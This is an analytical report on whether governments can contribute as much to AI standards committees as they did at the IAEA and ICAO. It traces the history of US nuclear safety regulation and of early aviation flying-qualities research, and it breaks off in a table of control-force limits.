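# State-born nuclear and aviation expertise and privately born frontier AI expertise: what governments can bring to expert standards committees

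## What a government can bring to an expert standards committee

An expert standards committee is a group of technical specialists that drafts or reviews safety rules for states to adopt. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs several such committees for nuclear and radiation safety, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) runs a larger set for international flight. Because governments choose most of the members, the quality of the rules depends partly on what governments know, or can find out, about the technology.

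Nuclear power and aviation are largely cases of state-born expertise, meaning know-how that people first built up in government laboratories, weapons programmes or armed forces, or under government contracts. Nuclear know-how began in weapons programmes, and aviation know-how developed alongside state laboratories and military buyers. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the practice of building them) is largely a case of privately born expertise, which people first built up inside companies and which the companies still hold. Neither label fits perfectly, because private contractors ran much of the early nuclear work, private inventors made the first powered flights, and public grants paid for a good deal of early AI research.

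The difference matters because several proposals for governing AI take the older bodies as models. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) observed that most frontier AI development takes place in the private sector, and proposed an international AI organisation that borrows from ICAO. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) compared a similar body with both ICAO and the IAEA. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. One objection to the analogy that she recorded is the role of non-state actors in AI research and development. For a standards committee, that objection raises the practical question of how much less governments can contribute when companies, rather than states, built the expertise.

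One reason to expect a difference is tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. A government can buy a design or read a manual, but tacit knowledge moves mainly with the people who have it. A state that has built reactors may employ such people in its ministries or at a national laboratory, a research site the state owns or funds, often run by a contractor. A state that has never built an advanced AI model has to hire AI experts, train its own or ask a company.

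### How the IAEA makes a safety standard

The IAEA has more than 130 safety standards, arranged in three layers. Safety Fundamentals set out principles, Safety Requirements set out what must be done to apply them, and Safety Guides recommend ways of meeting the requirements. States and operators may depart from a Safety Guide if they use other measures that meet the requirements, according to the IAEA's long-term plan for the series (IAEA, 2025).

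The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020), a manual for the people who run the procedure, divides the preparation of a standard into 14 steps. An agency technical officer begins with a document preparation profile, a proposal explaining why the agency needs a new or revised standard. The profile goes to an internal coordination committee, then to one or more of five review committees, and then to the Commission on Safety Standards, which oversees the whole series. Drafting starts only after all of them have approved it.

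The technical officer then proposes outside experts, including any committee members have put forward, and brings them together to work on the text. This takes two to twelve months. The manual specifies "external experts in the field" but does not require that they work for a government, so people from industry who build the systems can in principle join at this stage, before any state has formally seen a draft.

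The review committees read the draft next and decide whether it is ready for the member states, which normally have 120 days to comment. The agency expects each state to consult its own stakeholders and send back a single synthesis. When the agency circulated draft requirements for commissioning and operating nuclear power plants in 2025, the IAEA's *Explanatory Note* asked reviewers to identify the paragraph, propose new wording where appropriate and send their comments through a foreign ministry, a permanent mission or the national atomic energy authority. A reactor manufacturer that dislikes a clause can try to persuade its government or work through an organisation with observer status. The first route is stronger because, under the manual, a state's comment takes precedence over an observer's when the two conflict.

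After the technical officer revises the text, the review committees review it again, mainly to check how the officer handled the states' comments. The Commission on Safety Standards then endorses it. Fundamentals and Requirements also need approval from the Board of Governors, on which member states sit, while the Director General issues Safety Guides on his own authority.

This process is slow. The minimum times in the manual add up to about 23 months for the first eleven steps alone. The current transport regulations for radioactive material took four years, from the opening of the review in November 2021 to publication in December 2025, according to *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (2025) by the World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry body. Rostechnadzor (2025), the Russian nuclear regulator, reported that the Commission had backed proposals to cut the number of review stages from two to one and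 the review period from 120 days to 60.

Speed is only part of the difficulty with a young technology, because the IAEA procedure also works best when the experts already have shared experience to write down. The long-term plan requires "a certain level of maturity" in a subject before work on a Safety Guide begins, and suggests less formal publications where knowledge or experience is insufficient. In *Long-term strategy for IAEA safety standards adopted* (2025), the Swiss regulator ENSI named artificial intelligence as an example of a field that moves too quickly for the main series and is better suited to those less formal publications.

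Under the IAEA's *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees*, each state may nominate one senior representative to each of the five review committees, and a Deputy Director General appoints them. Members consult at home and then present "a national view". Germany, for instance, acts through its federal environment ministry, according to GRS's *Development of IAEA safety standards*. The IAEA's *TRANSSC Membership* (2025), the roster of the transport committee, lists 62 states.

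The Commission on Safety Standards is smaller and more senior. The IAEA's *Terms of Reference Commission on Safety Standards* reserve membership for officials responsible for nuclear or radiation safety rules in their own countries. The Director General appoints them for four years from the states' nominees, taking regional balance into account. The Swiss regulator counted 26 member countries in May 2025, and the Spanish regulator, CSN (2025), counted 25 that December.

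States are the members, but industry bodies take part in the detailed discussion as observers. The World Nuclear Transport Institute has had observer status at the IAEA for more than 20 years, and says it is active in both the transport committee and the technical groups that work on particular problems for the committee.

### How ICAO makes a standard

ICAO manages more than 12,000 Standards and Recommended Practices, set out in 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created the organisation. ICAO says they usually take about two years to go from proposal to adoption.

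Panels of specialists do most of the technical work. ICAO's *ANC Technical Panels* lists 19 of them, on subjects from runway design to dangerous goods. They work for the Air Navigation Commission, a group of 19 experts that manages ICAO's technical programme. The Commission gives each panel's finished draft a preliminary review, and ICAO then sends the proposal by letter to states and international organisations. After considering the replies, the Commission settles its final recommendation, which includes an impact assessment and an implementation plan, according to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*. ICAO's 36-state Council makes the final decision. Adoption requires a two-thirds vote, according to Poland's Civil Aviation Authority.

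Under the Chicago Convention, a majority of member states can block a new annex or amendment even after it is adopted, by registering disapproval. A state that cannot or will not follow an adopted standard in full must notify ICAO of the difference between the standard and its own practice. Other states can use these notices to see where that country's rules differ from the standard.

Commissioners serve in a different capacity from members of the IAEA's review committees. According to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*, which lists the membership as at 1 October 2026, states nominate the commissioners and the Council appoints them, but they act independently and do not represent any state or region. Several states can nominate a commissioner jointly, as eight European countries did.

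Industry has observer status here too. *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, lists eight bodies with this status, including associations of airlines, airports, pilots and aircraft manufacturers. Observers have no duty of independence, according to IFATCA's *David Perks*, and states can send observers as well. Industry's practical knowledge still reaches the top of the organisation. Associations of controllers, pilots, airlines and manufacturers recently informally briefed the ICAO Council on radio interference with satellite navigation, a problem their members meet in daily work.

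At both organisations, then, states control the decisions, but much of the detail comes from specialists who may work elsewhere. A committee member often has to judge a text that somebody else wrote. With good technical support at home, a member can tell whether a proposed limit is too loose or a manufacturer's objection is sound, instead of having to trust someone else's judgement.

### Five contributions

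What a government brings to this work can be divided into five parts, which a state may hold in very different amounts.

System knowledge means knowing how a reactor, an aircraft or an AI model is designed and built and how it behaves. ICAO's Navigation Systems Panel, for example, develops provisions for satellite navigation, including GPS and GLONASS. The United States operates GPS and Russia operates GLONASS, so each government can ask its own engineers how the signals behave.

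Hazard knowledge means knowing the harm to be prevented, such as how cyberattacks, pathogens or nuclear weapons work. An agency can have it without knowing much about the system itself. In 2026, the Commission on Safety Standards examined draft guidance on the cybersecurity of instrumentation systems (CSN, 2026). A security agency that studies how attackers break into industrial equipment can contribute to such guidance even if none of its staff has ever designed a reactor.

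Test capability is the staff, facilities and methods needed to check a manufacturer's claim independently. Under the IAEA's transport regulations, containers for the more dangerous radioactive cargoes must withstand a nine-metre drop and a 30-minute fire at 800°C. A state with its own drop tower and fire-test site can run these tests itself, while other states have to rely on a foreign laboratory or on the manufacturer's results.

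Aviation has gone furthest in making records of accidents, near misses and defects available to the people who write rules. ICAO has a panel on accident investigation and a separate working group on flight recorders, meant to ensure that recordings are available when investigators need them.

A government can bring legal authority, the power to turn an agreed text into an obligation. Most states use the IAEA's standards as a benchmark when they write or change their own nuclear rules, though publication alone does not make the standards binding. The members of the Commission on Safety Standards are senior officials in the regulatory bodies that write these rules, so they can judge from experience whether an inspector could enforce a proposed requirement.

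Whether a technology began in government or in private companies affects some of these contributions more than others. It affects legal authority least, because a government has that whether or not it invented the technology. That authority also gives a government much of its access to records of failures, since a legislature can require companies to report accidents. A government may have gained its knowledge of hazards separately, so one that has never trained an AI model may still know far more than any AI company about nerve agents or nuclear weapons. Private origin should most limit a government's knowledge of the system itself. The effect on test capability lies in between, because a government can pay for staff and equipment, but its testers still need access to the system and enough understanding of it to know what to test.

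State-born expertise also often comes with secrecy, so a government may not be free to share what it knows. A weapons laboratory may employ the best-informed person on a subject and forbid that person to explain it to a committee. Hatz summarises a study by Ding of nuclear safety cooperation between the United States and Russia or China, which found that help with the more complex technologies required a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Companies guard trade secrets for other reasons, but with much the same effect on a committee's work.

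### The claim and its rival

The claim to be tested is that states that created a technology send committee members who know it first-hand or can call on public employees who do, while other states must rely on companies for that knowledge. If this is right, governments will be weaker participants in an AI standards committee than they have been at the IAEA or ICAO, and copying the structure of those bodies will not make up for that weakness.

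Governments can borrow expertise from industry in several ways. A committee may admit industry observers, as the IAEA and ICAO do. A national regulator may rely on a designee, a company employee authorised to make safety findings on its behalf. Governments may also leave much of the rule-writing to a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, often under government supervision. Each arrangement gives public bodies access to knowledge they lack, but also risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, either out of self-interest or because it depends on the industry's knowledge. Dependence is the more relevant danger here, since it can affect even an honest official who cannot check what the company's engineers tell him.

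The rival view is that origin matters much less than what states build later. Regulators, in this view, gain their knowledge because governments pay for laboratories, train inspectors, investigate accidents and keep skilled staff. A state can start or stop doing these things whether or not it invented the technology. Supporters can point out that New Zealand and Mauritania, which have never built a nuclear weapon or a power reactor, sit on the IAEA's transport committee with the United States and Russia. For most member states, nuclear expertise originally came from abroad. Governments are trying to build knowledge of AI in the same way through government AI institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

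The two views lead to different expectations. If origin is decisive, regulators in the founding states should remain technically independent of manufacturers for decades, and latecomers should stay dependent however much they spend. If later investment is decisive, some founding states should have lost their independence through neglect, and some latecomers should have gained it. Both could matter, because early state involvement may give a government skilled staff whom it then keeps or loses depending on later budgets.

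No controlled experiment can separate these effects, because nobody can assign technologies at random to state or private origin and compare the committees that follow. The three main cases also differ in much more than origin. A reactor stays in one place and an inspector can visit it before it starts up, whereas a company can copy an AI model to other computers and change it within weeks. Aviation experts have had more than a century of crashes to learn from.

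The available evidence is indirect. Historical records show where knowledge began and how it moved, and staff and budget figures show who holds it now. Published work by government AI institutes shows directly what states can find out about models that companies built, but this work is recent. Accident inquiries sometimes reveal how far a regulator depended on a manufacturer's engineers, but they mostly cover cases that went wrong. Other industries offer comparisons, and formal models and statistical studies examine how experts behave when they have a stake in the outcome. Committee charters and rosters show who may speak and who may decide, but they are less informative about competence. The IAEA's transport roster, for example, gives each member's name and country, but not their employer or whether they have ever worked on the thing being regulated.

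## The historical record on nuclear power

A single federal agency controlled the whole American field in its early years, so official histories and government files show where many of the country's reactor specialists trained.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, owned all fissionable material in the United States and the plants that made bomb components. Walker and Wellock call this a virtual government monopoly in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010). In January 1947 the AEC took over the laboratories and factories of the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bombs. Nearly everyone in the country who had designed or run a reactor came with them.

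Most of those people worked for companies or universities, not the government. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), an official history of nuclear regulation, reports that in 1952 the AEC employed about 6,700 people and its contractors about 135,000, or roughly 95% of the total. General Electric ran the Hanford plutonium works, DuPont ran Savannah River and Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge, while universities managed the weapons laboratories and several civilian ones.

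These firms also supplied engineering judgement. The physicists who designed the first large reactor at Hanford asked for 1,500 fuel channels, but DuPont's engineers built 2,004 to leave a margin for error. In September 1944 the reactor shut down because xenon, a by-product of fission, was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. Loading fuel into the spare channels solved the problem.

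The state kept this knowledge mainly because it owned the sites. When Monsanto withdrew from the Clinton laboratory at Oak Ridge, the laboratory carried on under another operator (Hewlett and Duncan, *Atomic Shield*, 1972). The Idaho reactor testing site has had seven successive operators since 1950, beginning with an oil company, Phillips Petroleum, according to a list published by Idaho National Laboratory (2024). When the AEC sought a new contractor for much of that site in 1965, the contract covered 1,800 people, from bus drivers to scientists (Idaho National Laboratory, *The Shaw Effect*, 2024). The AEC wanted a firm that intended to invest in nuclear power. The winner, Aerojet, wanted the work partly to give its staff the experience to compete in that market.

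### The first safety committee

In 1947 the AEC asked a small group of scientists to judge the safety of its own planned reactors. Edward Teller, a physicist from the bomb project, chaired this Reactor Safeguard Committee. Another member, John Wheeler, had worked with DuPont on the Hanford reactors. They had almost no accident record to study, so they reasoned from the hazard: they assumed that a reactor might release its radioactive contents, and asked how far away people should live. In 1950 the committee proposed a rule of thumb:

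R = 0.01 × √P

Here R is the radius, in miles, of the area to keep clear, and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A 50,000-kilowatt test reactor needed about 2.2 miles. A reactor producing 3 million kilowatts of heat, typical of the large commercial plants utilities were ordering by the late 1960s, would have needed more than 17 miles, which would have ruled out most sites near cities.

General Electric's engineers found a way around the distance rule. For a submarine reactor prototype at West Milton, New York, they enclosed the reactor in a steel sphere 225 feet across to hold in anything an accident released. Later civilian plants relied on the same principle, called containment. The idea came from a company, though the government was paying for the work and the reactor was a government one.

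In 1953 the AEC merged Teller's group with a second advisory panel to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. By the 1960s the committee had up to 15 members, who usually met for three days a month. Most worked full-time at universities, national laboratories or other research institutions. Walker notes that the rules barred employees of the nuclear industry, although some retired industry officials served. The committee could exclude industry employees only because the government had paid for enough expertise elsewhere to fill the seats.

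### How companies and other countries got in

The nuclear industry's most successful design, the pressurised-water reactor, came from the navy. Westinghouse developed it for submarines under Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of naval reactors, and tested the prototype in Idaho in 1953. Rickover's organisation then directed construction of Shippingport in Pennsylvania, the first full-scale American nuclear power station, which began producing electricity in December 1957. Westinghouse designed the reactor, the AEC owned it, and a local utility, Duquesne Light, operated the plant. The project trained a manufacturer, a utility and a group of government engineers.

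By then Congress had ended the monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors and opened much of the technical data to them. It also made the AEC responsible for making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards.

Other governments gained access at about the same time. In August 1955 delegates from 73 countries met in Geneva for a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, where the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union released large amounts of previously secret reactor research. Oak Ridge exhibited a small working reactor, which Switzerland bought. A country with no bomb programme could now obtain the published science and a reactor on which to train its own specialists. When the IAEA was established in July 1957, with a statute that authorised it to set safety standards, its founders could draw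 on open literature that had barely existed three years earlier.

At home, the AEC's two civilian jobs soon came into conflict. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an advanced reactor, a fast breeder, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The safeguards committee concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The AEC's regulatory staff was more optimistic, and the commissioners voted three to one to grant a conditional permit. When the governor of Michigan asked for the committee's report, the AEC refused to give it to him.

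Congress responded in 1957 by giving the committee a legal basis and requiring it to publish its advice on licences. It did not create a separate regulator. According to Walker and Wellock, the staff of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC had studied that option and advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. A shortage of experts therefore delayed independent regulation even in the country that had invented the technology.

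### Britain and the Windscale fire

British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut their government off from American nuclear information. Britain built its own programme from what its scientists remembered and could work out for themselves. In 1954 it placed the work under the Atomic Energy Authority, a public body responsible for both weapons and civilian research.

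In October 1957 a fire broke out in a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England. Operators had been heating the reactor's graphite core to release energy that radiation had stored in it, and some of the fuel overheated and caught fire. Radioactive iodine spread over the surrounding farmland, and the authorities stopped milk sales across about 200 square miles. Filters at the top of the chimney caught some of the radioactive material. John Cockcroft, the physicist who ran the government's research laboratory at Harwell, had insisted on them during construction, although some engineers thought them unnecessary.

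William Penney, who directed the Authority's weapons work, led the inquiry. It found that the instruments were poorly placed for this heating operation and that the operators lacked adequate instructions. The government published a summary but kept the full report secret until 1988. Parliament passed a licensing law in 1959, which led to a nuclear inspectorate within the Ministry of Power, but the Authority's own sites remained exempt from licensing.

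Windscale suggests that state-born expertise does not reliably produce independent oversight. One public body designed the reactor, operated it and supplied the head of the accident inquiry. The British state had the system knowledge, but hardly anyone outside that body could use it to check the body's work.

### What the state owned that a manufacturer did not

The clearest advantage of state-born expertise was the ability to destroy reactors on purpose. *Argonne National Laboratory's fast reactors in Idaho* (Blomquist, 2024) identifies the Manhattan Project scientist Walter Zinn as Argonne's founding director. Zinn led tests in Idaho that ended in 1954 with the deliberate destruction of a small reactor. Later teams there set off power surges to see how fuel behaved. Manufacturers had little reason to pay for such work, and few private sites were remote enough for it.

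By the early 1960s the most pressing problem was loss of coolant. If a large pipe breaks, losing the water stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, which can melt the core unless an emergency system delivers water in time. In 1963 Phillips began a $19.4 million programme to study this kind of accident in a purpose-built reactor called LOFT, short for Loss-of-Fluid Test. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the original plan was to install ordinary commercial cooling components, break an 18-inch pipe, withhold the emergency water and measure what escaped as the fuel melted.

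The Idaho teams also wrote accident codes, computer programs that calculate pressure, water flow and temperature during an accident. These mattered to regulators because nobody could test a full-sized power station to destruction. A regulator with a reliable code could check a manufacturer's calculations, but no one could be sure the code was right without experiments such as LOFT.

The need for such checks grew faster than the AEC's capacity to make them. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price, and a sales war with Westinghouse followed. By the end of the decade manufacturers were designing plants of 1,000 megawatts, although utilities had only operated units of about 200 megawatts or less. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about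 600 percent, according to Walker and Wellock.

Larger cores also weakened the case for relying on containment. An AEC task force reported in 1967 that a melted core in a large plant might breach the containment building if the emergency cooling failed. Public safety now depended much more on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a real accident.

The regulators could not simply order the tests they needed, because another part of the AEC, the reactor development division under Milton Shaw, controlled the research money. Shaw had worked for Rickover and imposed strict quality standards on LOFT, which added to the delays. His superiors gave priority to the fast breeder. Spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. LOFT's main test, once expected in 1968, had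 slipped to late 1974 at the earliest.

Manufacturers thought much of this research unnecessary. They were already paying for their own experiments on emergency cooling, and they argued that the AEC was studying accidents too unlikely to matter. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry task force, complained that the programme was too slow and diffuse to help anyone design a plant. The programme was slow, as he said, but the regulatory staff replied that it could not rule out these unlikely accidents, and the safeguards committee wanted measurements to confirm the manufacturers' margins of safety.

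### The emergency core cooling hearings

The disagreement became urgent at the end of 1970. While LOFT was still under construction, Idaho researchers ran four tests on a much smaller rig called Semiscale. Its electrically heated core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. The researchers heated the core, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

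The Semiscale test rig was a poor copy of a power station. It had one cooling loop, whereas commercial plants had two to four, so the emergency water had fewer routes to the core. The tests showed that the methods used to predict cooling performance did not account for something important, but they could not show that a real system would fail.

Oak Ridge scientists also found problems with the metal cladding that holds the fuel. Industry experiments had suggested that the cladding would swell by no more than 60 percent in an accident, but the Oak Ridge team found that swelling might exceed 100 percent and block the flow of water. Manufacturers also held that cladding would survive as long as it stayed below 2,700°F. At Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Oak Ridge had measured a quantity that the manufacturer had also measured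 and gotten a different answer, which is what a committee most needs from a national laboratory.

The AEC tried to keep the findings from the public and even from its overseers in Congress. Stephen Hanauer, who led a regulatory task force on the problem, learned that eight of the twelve Idaho researchers on LOFT support work were about to lose their jobs for lack of money, and that the Semiscale rig had already gone for rebuilding. The *Washington Post* published the story on 26 May 1971. The next day, members of the safeguards committee met regulators and Idaho researchers at Chicago's O'Hare airport to discuss the research programme, as the attendance list in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Safety Research Subcommittee Meeting* (1971) shows.

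In June, before the task force had finished, the AEC issued interim criteria that took effect at once. In a loss-of-coolant accident the cladding was to stay below 2,300°F, and no more than 1 percent of it could react with water or steam. Manufacturers also had to assume that the emergency water injected in the first phase of the accident would miss the core, as it had in the Semiscale tests. Some plants would have to run at lower power to comply.

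William Cottrell, who directed Oak Ridge's nuclear safety programme, told the AEC that his staff doubted whether the 2,300°F limit would prevent brittleness in all conditions. Then, in December 1971, a licensing board declined to approve the Indian Point II plant near New York because it considered the information on emergency cooling insufficient. To avoid arguing the same issue for every plant, the AEC decided to hold one national hearing.

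The hearing opened in January 1972 and took 135 days of sessions over a year and a half, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Regulators, manufacturers and laboratory scientists testified. A coalition of citizens' groups opposed the criteria with technical help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, and the coalition's lawyer cross-examined the government's experts. Philip Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge specialist in fuel behaviour, testified that he had reservations about the criteria and named colleagues who shared them. The hearing showed that the AEC's experts were divided, and it damaged the agency's reputation.

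The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards took part more guardedly. In a letter to the AEC's chairman, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), its members asked that their advice reach the public only as written consensus reports. The committee later answered the opponents' written questions under oath (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1972). A consensus report gives a regulator a clear recommendation but can hide how uncertain individual members are. Cross-examining the laboratory scientists one by one revealed their uncertainty.

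By April 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) own regulatory staff was proposing changes to the interim policy, which its *Concluding Statement of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) covers in a separate section. The final rule, announced that December, lowered the temperature limit from 2,300°F to 2,200°F, limited how deeply the cladding could oxidise and tightened the requirements for the calculations that manufacturers submitted. Walker and Wellock describe the revisions as small but important. Some critics remained dissatisfied. Opponents had also asked the AEC to shut down or reduce power at twenty plants because they considered the interim criteria inadequate. The AEC refused, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 1975, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975).

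LOFT did not run its first nuclear loss-of-coolant test until December 1978. The fuel stayed cooler than the cautious licensing calculations had predicted, so the manufacturers had been largely right that their systems had a safety margin. In 1971, however, they could not prove it, and the government could not check. The dispute also shows that owning a laboratory does not ensure that a government will use it well. The AEC had better evidence than any outsider, yet it underfunded the tests, tried to hide the results and wrote its first rule before its own specialists had finished their work.

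### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Congress split the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, took over the regulatory work, and a separate agency took over energy research and development. The AEC's regulators moved to the NRC, so it started with a technical staff. The law also gave the NRC its own research office, so its staff no longer had to ask a reactor development division for safety experiments.

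Individual careers show how nuclear expertise reached the regulators. Hanauer had been a professor of nuclear engineering and chairman of the safeguards committee before he joined the AEC's regulatory staff. Joseph Hendrie, a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, attended the O'Hare meeting as a committee member and was chairman of the NRC by 1979. An NRC official is the obvious American nominee for the IAEA's Commission on Safety Standards, and can call on people with this kind of background.

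That supply of experience depended on continued spending. Idaho National Laboratory reports that research at the site was shrinking rapidly by the mid-1980s. One series of fuel tests ended in 1970, an important test reactor was retired in 1981, and another went on standby in 1985. The US government still had its archives, codes and experienced staff, but younger engineers had fewer chances to learn by running dangerous experiments themselves.

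Historical records cannot show whether a government that had never owned a reactor would have found the cooling problem. Semiscale used electric heat and a nine-inch core, so a university or a regulator with a modest budget could have built something like it without a bomb programme. LOFT is harder to imagine without the state, since it needed a remote site, a working reactor and years of funding for an experiment with no product to sell. If private firms had developed nuclear power alone, they might have shared such a facility after a serious accident, or a government might have forced them to pay for one. Without the early subsidies and government insurance that encouraged the rush to large reactors, the firms might also have built smaller plants for longer.

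## The historical record on aviation

Powered flight was a private invention, so aviation is only partly a case of state-born expertise. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, paid for their own experiments and first flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903. The US War Department had put $50,000 into a rival machine by the scientist Samuel Langley, which had fallen into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights' flight. For several years afterwards, no government employed anyone who knew as much about flying as the brothers did.

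Much of what the Wright brothers knew was tacit. In *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* (1988), the engineer Walter Vincenti explains that European experimenters had worked mostly with unpiloted models. Without a pilot to correct it, a model must be stable to fly successfully, meaning that it returns to steady flight by itself after a gust, so the Europeans concentrated on stability and neglected control. The Wrights flew an unstable machine and learned to correct it continually, as a cyclist does. Europeans began to combine the two approaches in earnest only after Wilbur demonstrated controlled flight in France in 1908.

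### How states caught up

Governments began by buying aeroplanes. In December 1907 the US Army invited bids for a machine that could carry two people at 40 miles an hour and stay up for at least an hour. The Wrights' first trial aircraft crashed in September 1908, killing an army officer, Thomas Selfridge. The army accepted an improved machine in 1909 for $30,000, including a bonus for speed. The army's terms required the seller to teach two men to fly, so it bought some of the Wrights' skill along with the aircraft.

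Britain went further and designed its own aircraft. The army's balloon factory at Farnborough became the Royal Aircraft Factory in 1912. Its engineers drew on new research into stability, including wind-tunnel work at the National Physical Laboratory, another state body. Private firms built many of the Factory's designs. One of these, the B.E.2c, was so stable that it almost flew itself. That suited a crew observing the ground, but the aircraft manoeuvred poorly, and German fighters shot down many of them in 1915 and 1916. The Factory had learned how to make an aeroplane stable before anyone knew how much stability a pilot in combat would want. Private manufacturers and their allies in Parliament attacked the Factory, and by the end of the war it had largely turned from design to research.

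In the United States, Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in March 1915 because American aviation had fallen far behind that of the warring European countries. William Phillips, who joined its staff in 1940, writes in NASA's *Journey in Aeronautical Research* that its unpaid members came from the armed services, industry, universities and research bodies. They met two or three times a year and oversaw a laboratory at Langley Field, Virginia. Research there began in 1920 with four professionals and 11 technicians, and twenty years later the laboratory still had fewer than 750 employees. The government also brought one of aviation's private inventors into the committee, where Orville Wright was a member in 1940.

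War gave governments far more aircraft to learn from. American factories built roughly 300,000 military aircraft during the Second World War, and the armed services remained huge customers afterwards. In the first 30 months of the Korean War, manufacturers delivered more than 15,000 military aircraft to American and NATO forces, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *The 1952 Aircraft Year Book*.

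Regulation came more slowly. The Paris Convention of 1919, which the victors of the First World War drew up, recognised each state's sovereignty over its airspace and required aircraft on international flights to carry a certificate of airworthiness. It also set up a permanent commission, a forerunner of ICAO, to update the technical rules. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

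American manufacturers and airlines had asked for a federal safety regulator before Congress created the first one with the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Industry leaders believed that aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal action on safety, according to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*. The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and enforce traffic rules. It also required him to promote air commerce, which gave him much the same dual duty to regulate and promote an industry that later caused trouble at the Atomic Energy Commission.

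### Turning pilots' opinions into numbers

A certificate of airworthiness raises the question of what a safe aeroplane is like to fly. Flying qualities are the features of stability and control that make an aircraft safe and easy to handle. In 1920 nobody could specify them. Pilots called one aeroplane pleasant and another heavy, but designers had no reliable way to turn such remarks into dimensions.

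Experts did not even agree that an aeroplane should be stable. In 1921 Frederick Norton and the test pilot Eddie Allen, who had spent two years on flight tests at Langley, reported that pilots generally could not tell a stable machine from an unstable one. By 1935 designers considered the need for stability obvious. Vincenti attributes the shift mainly to changes in the pilot's job. Flights had become longer and more tiring, landing speeds had risen, and pilots were flying in cloud and taking their hands off the controls to work a radio. A committee meeting in 1920 could hardly have foreseen that the right answer would change as aeroplanes came to be used differently.

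The first American attempt to write requirements for flying qualities came from a commercial project. In the 1930s the Douglas Aircraft Company was planning a large four-engined airliner, the DC-4, and hired Edward Warner, a member of NACA's main committee, as a consultant. Warner asked airline pilots, engineers at airlines and manufacturers, and researchers what they considered good flying qualities and how to test for them. He took the results to NACA and asked for help.

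NACA staff turned his survey into a list of measurable requirements and tested the list in the autumn of 1937 on a Stinson SR-8E, a five-seat single-engined aircraft. Hartley Soule, who reported the trial in *Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (1940), had to improvise some of the equipment. His team adapted a Bendix car-brake gauge to measure the force on the rudder pedal. Because other organisations did not have NACA's special recorders, the team also tested ordinary cockpit instruments by filming the dials with a small cine camera, but the stopwatch hands were too thin to show up on the film.

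Soule warned that most of the numbers in the draft requirements were unreliable for lack of data. One requirement concerned the phugoid, a slow rise and fall in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back. The draft required each cycle to last at least 40 seconds and the motion to shrink to a fifth of its original size within four cycles. The Stinson's cycle was too short at every speed up to 140 miles an hour.

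Robert Gilruth, a young engineer at Langley, then took over the programme, with Melvin Gough as chief test pilot. They fitted each aircraft with instruments that recorded its speed, acceleration and rotation, and the position of the controls and the force on them. The pilot flew a fixed set of manoeuvres, and the engineers compared the records with his opinion of the aircraft. By 1941 they had fully tested 16 aircraft, from light planes to the Boeing XB-15, a bomber with a 150-foot wingspan. The army lent most of them, and private companies supplied others at the request of the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency.

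The comparison showed that the phugoid hardly mattered. Pilots corrected it without noticing, and its damping had no bearing on how well they could fly, so Gilruth, in *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes*, dropped the requirement altogether. He also left out any requirement for spiral stability, which stops an aircraft from gradually veering into a diving turn when the pilot leaves the controls alone. Some forces on the controls, by contrast, mattered a great deal. His limits included these:

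| Quantity | Limit | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pull on the controls per g, fighters and other light types | Less than 6 lb | Fighter pilots found higher forces heavy |
| Pull per g, transports and heavy bombers | Less than 50 lb | These aircraft do not manoeuvre continually |
| Steady pull needed to reach the maximum permitted load | At least 30 lb | A pilot should not overload the structure by accident |
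| Elevator force when landing | At most 35 lb on a stick, 50 lb on a wheel | About 80 percent of what a pilot can exert with one hand |
| Rudder force | At most 180 lb | About 90 percent of what an average pilot can exert |

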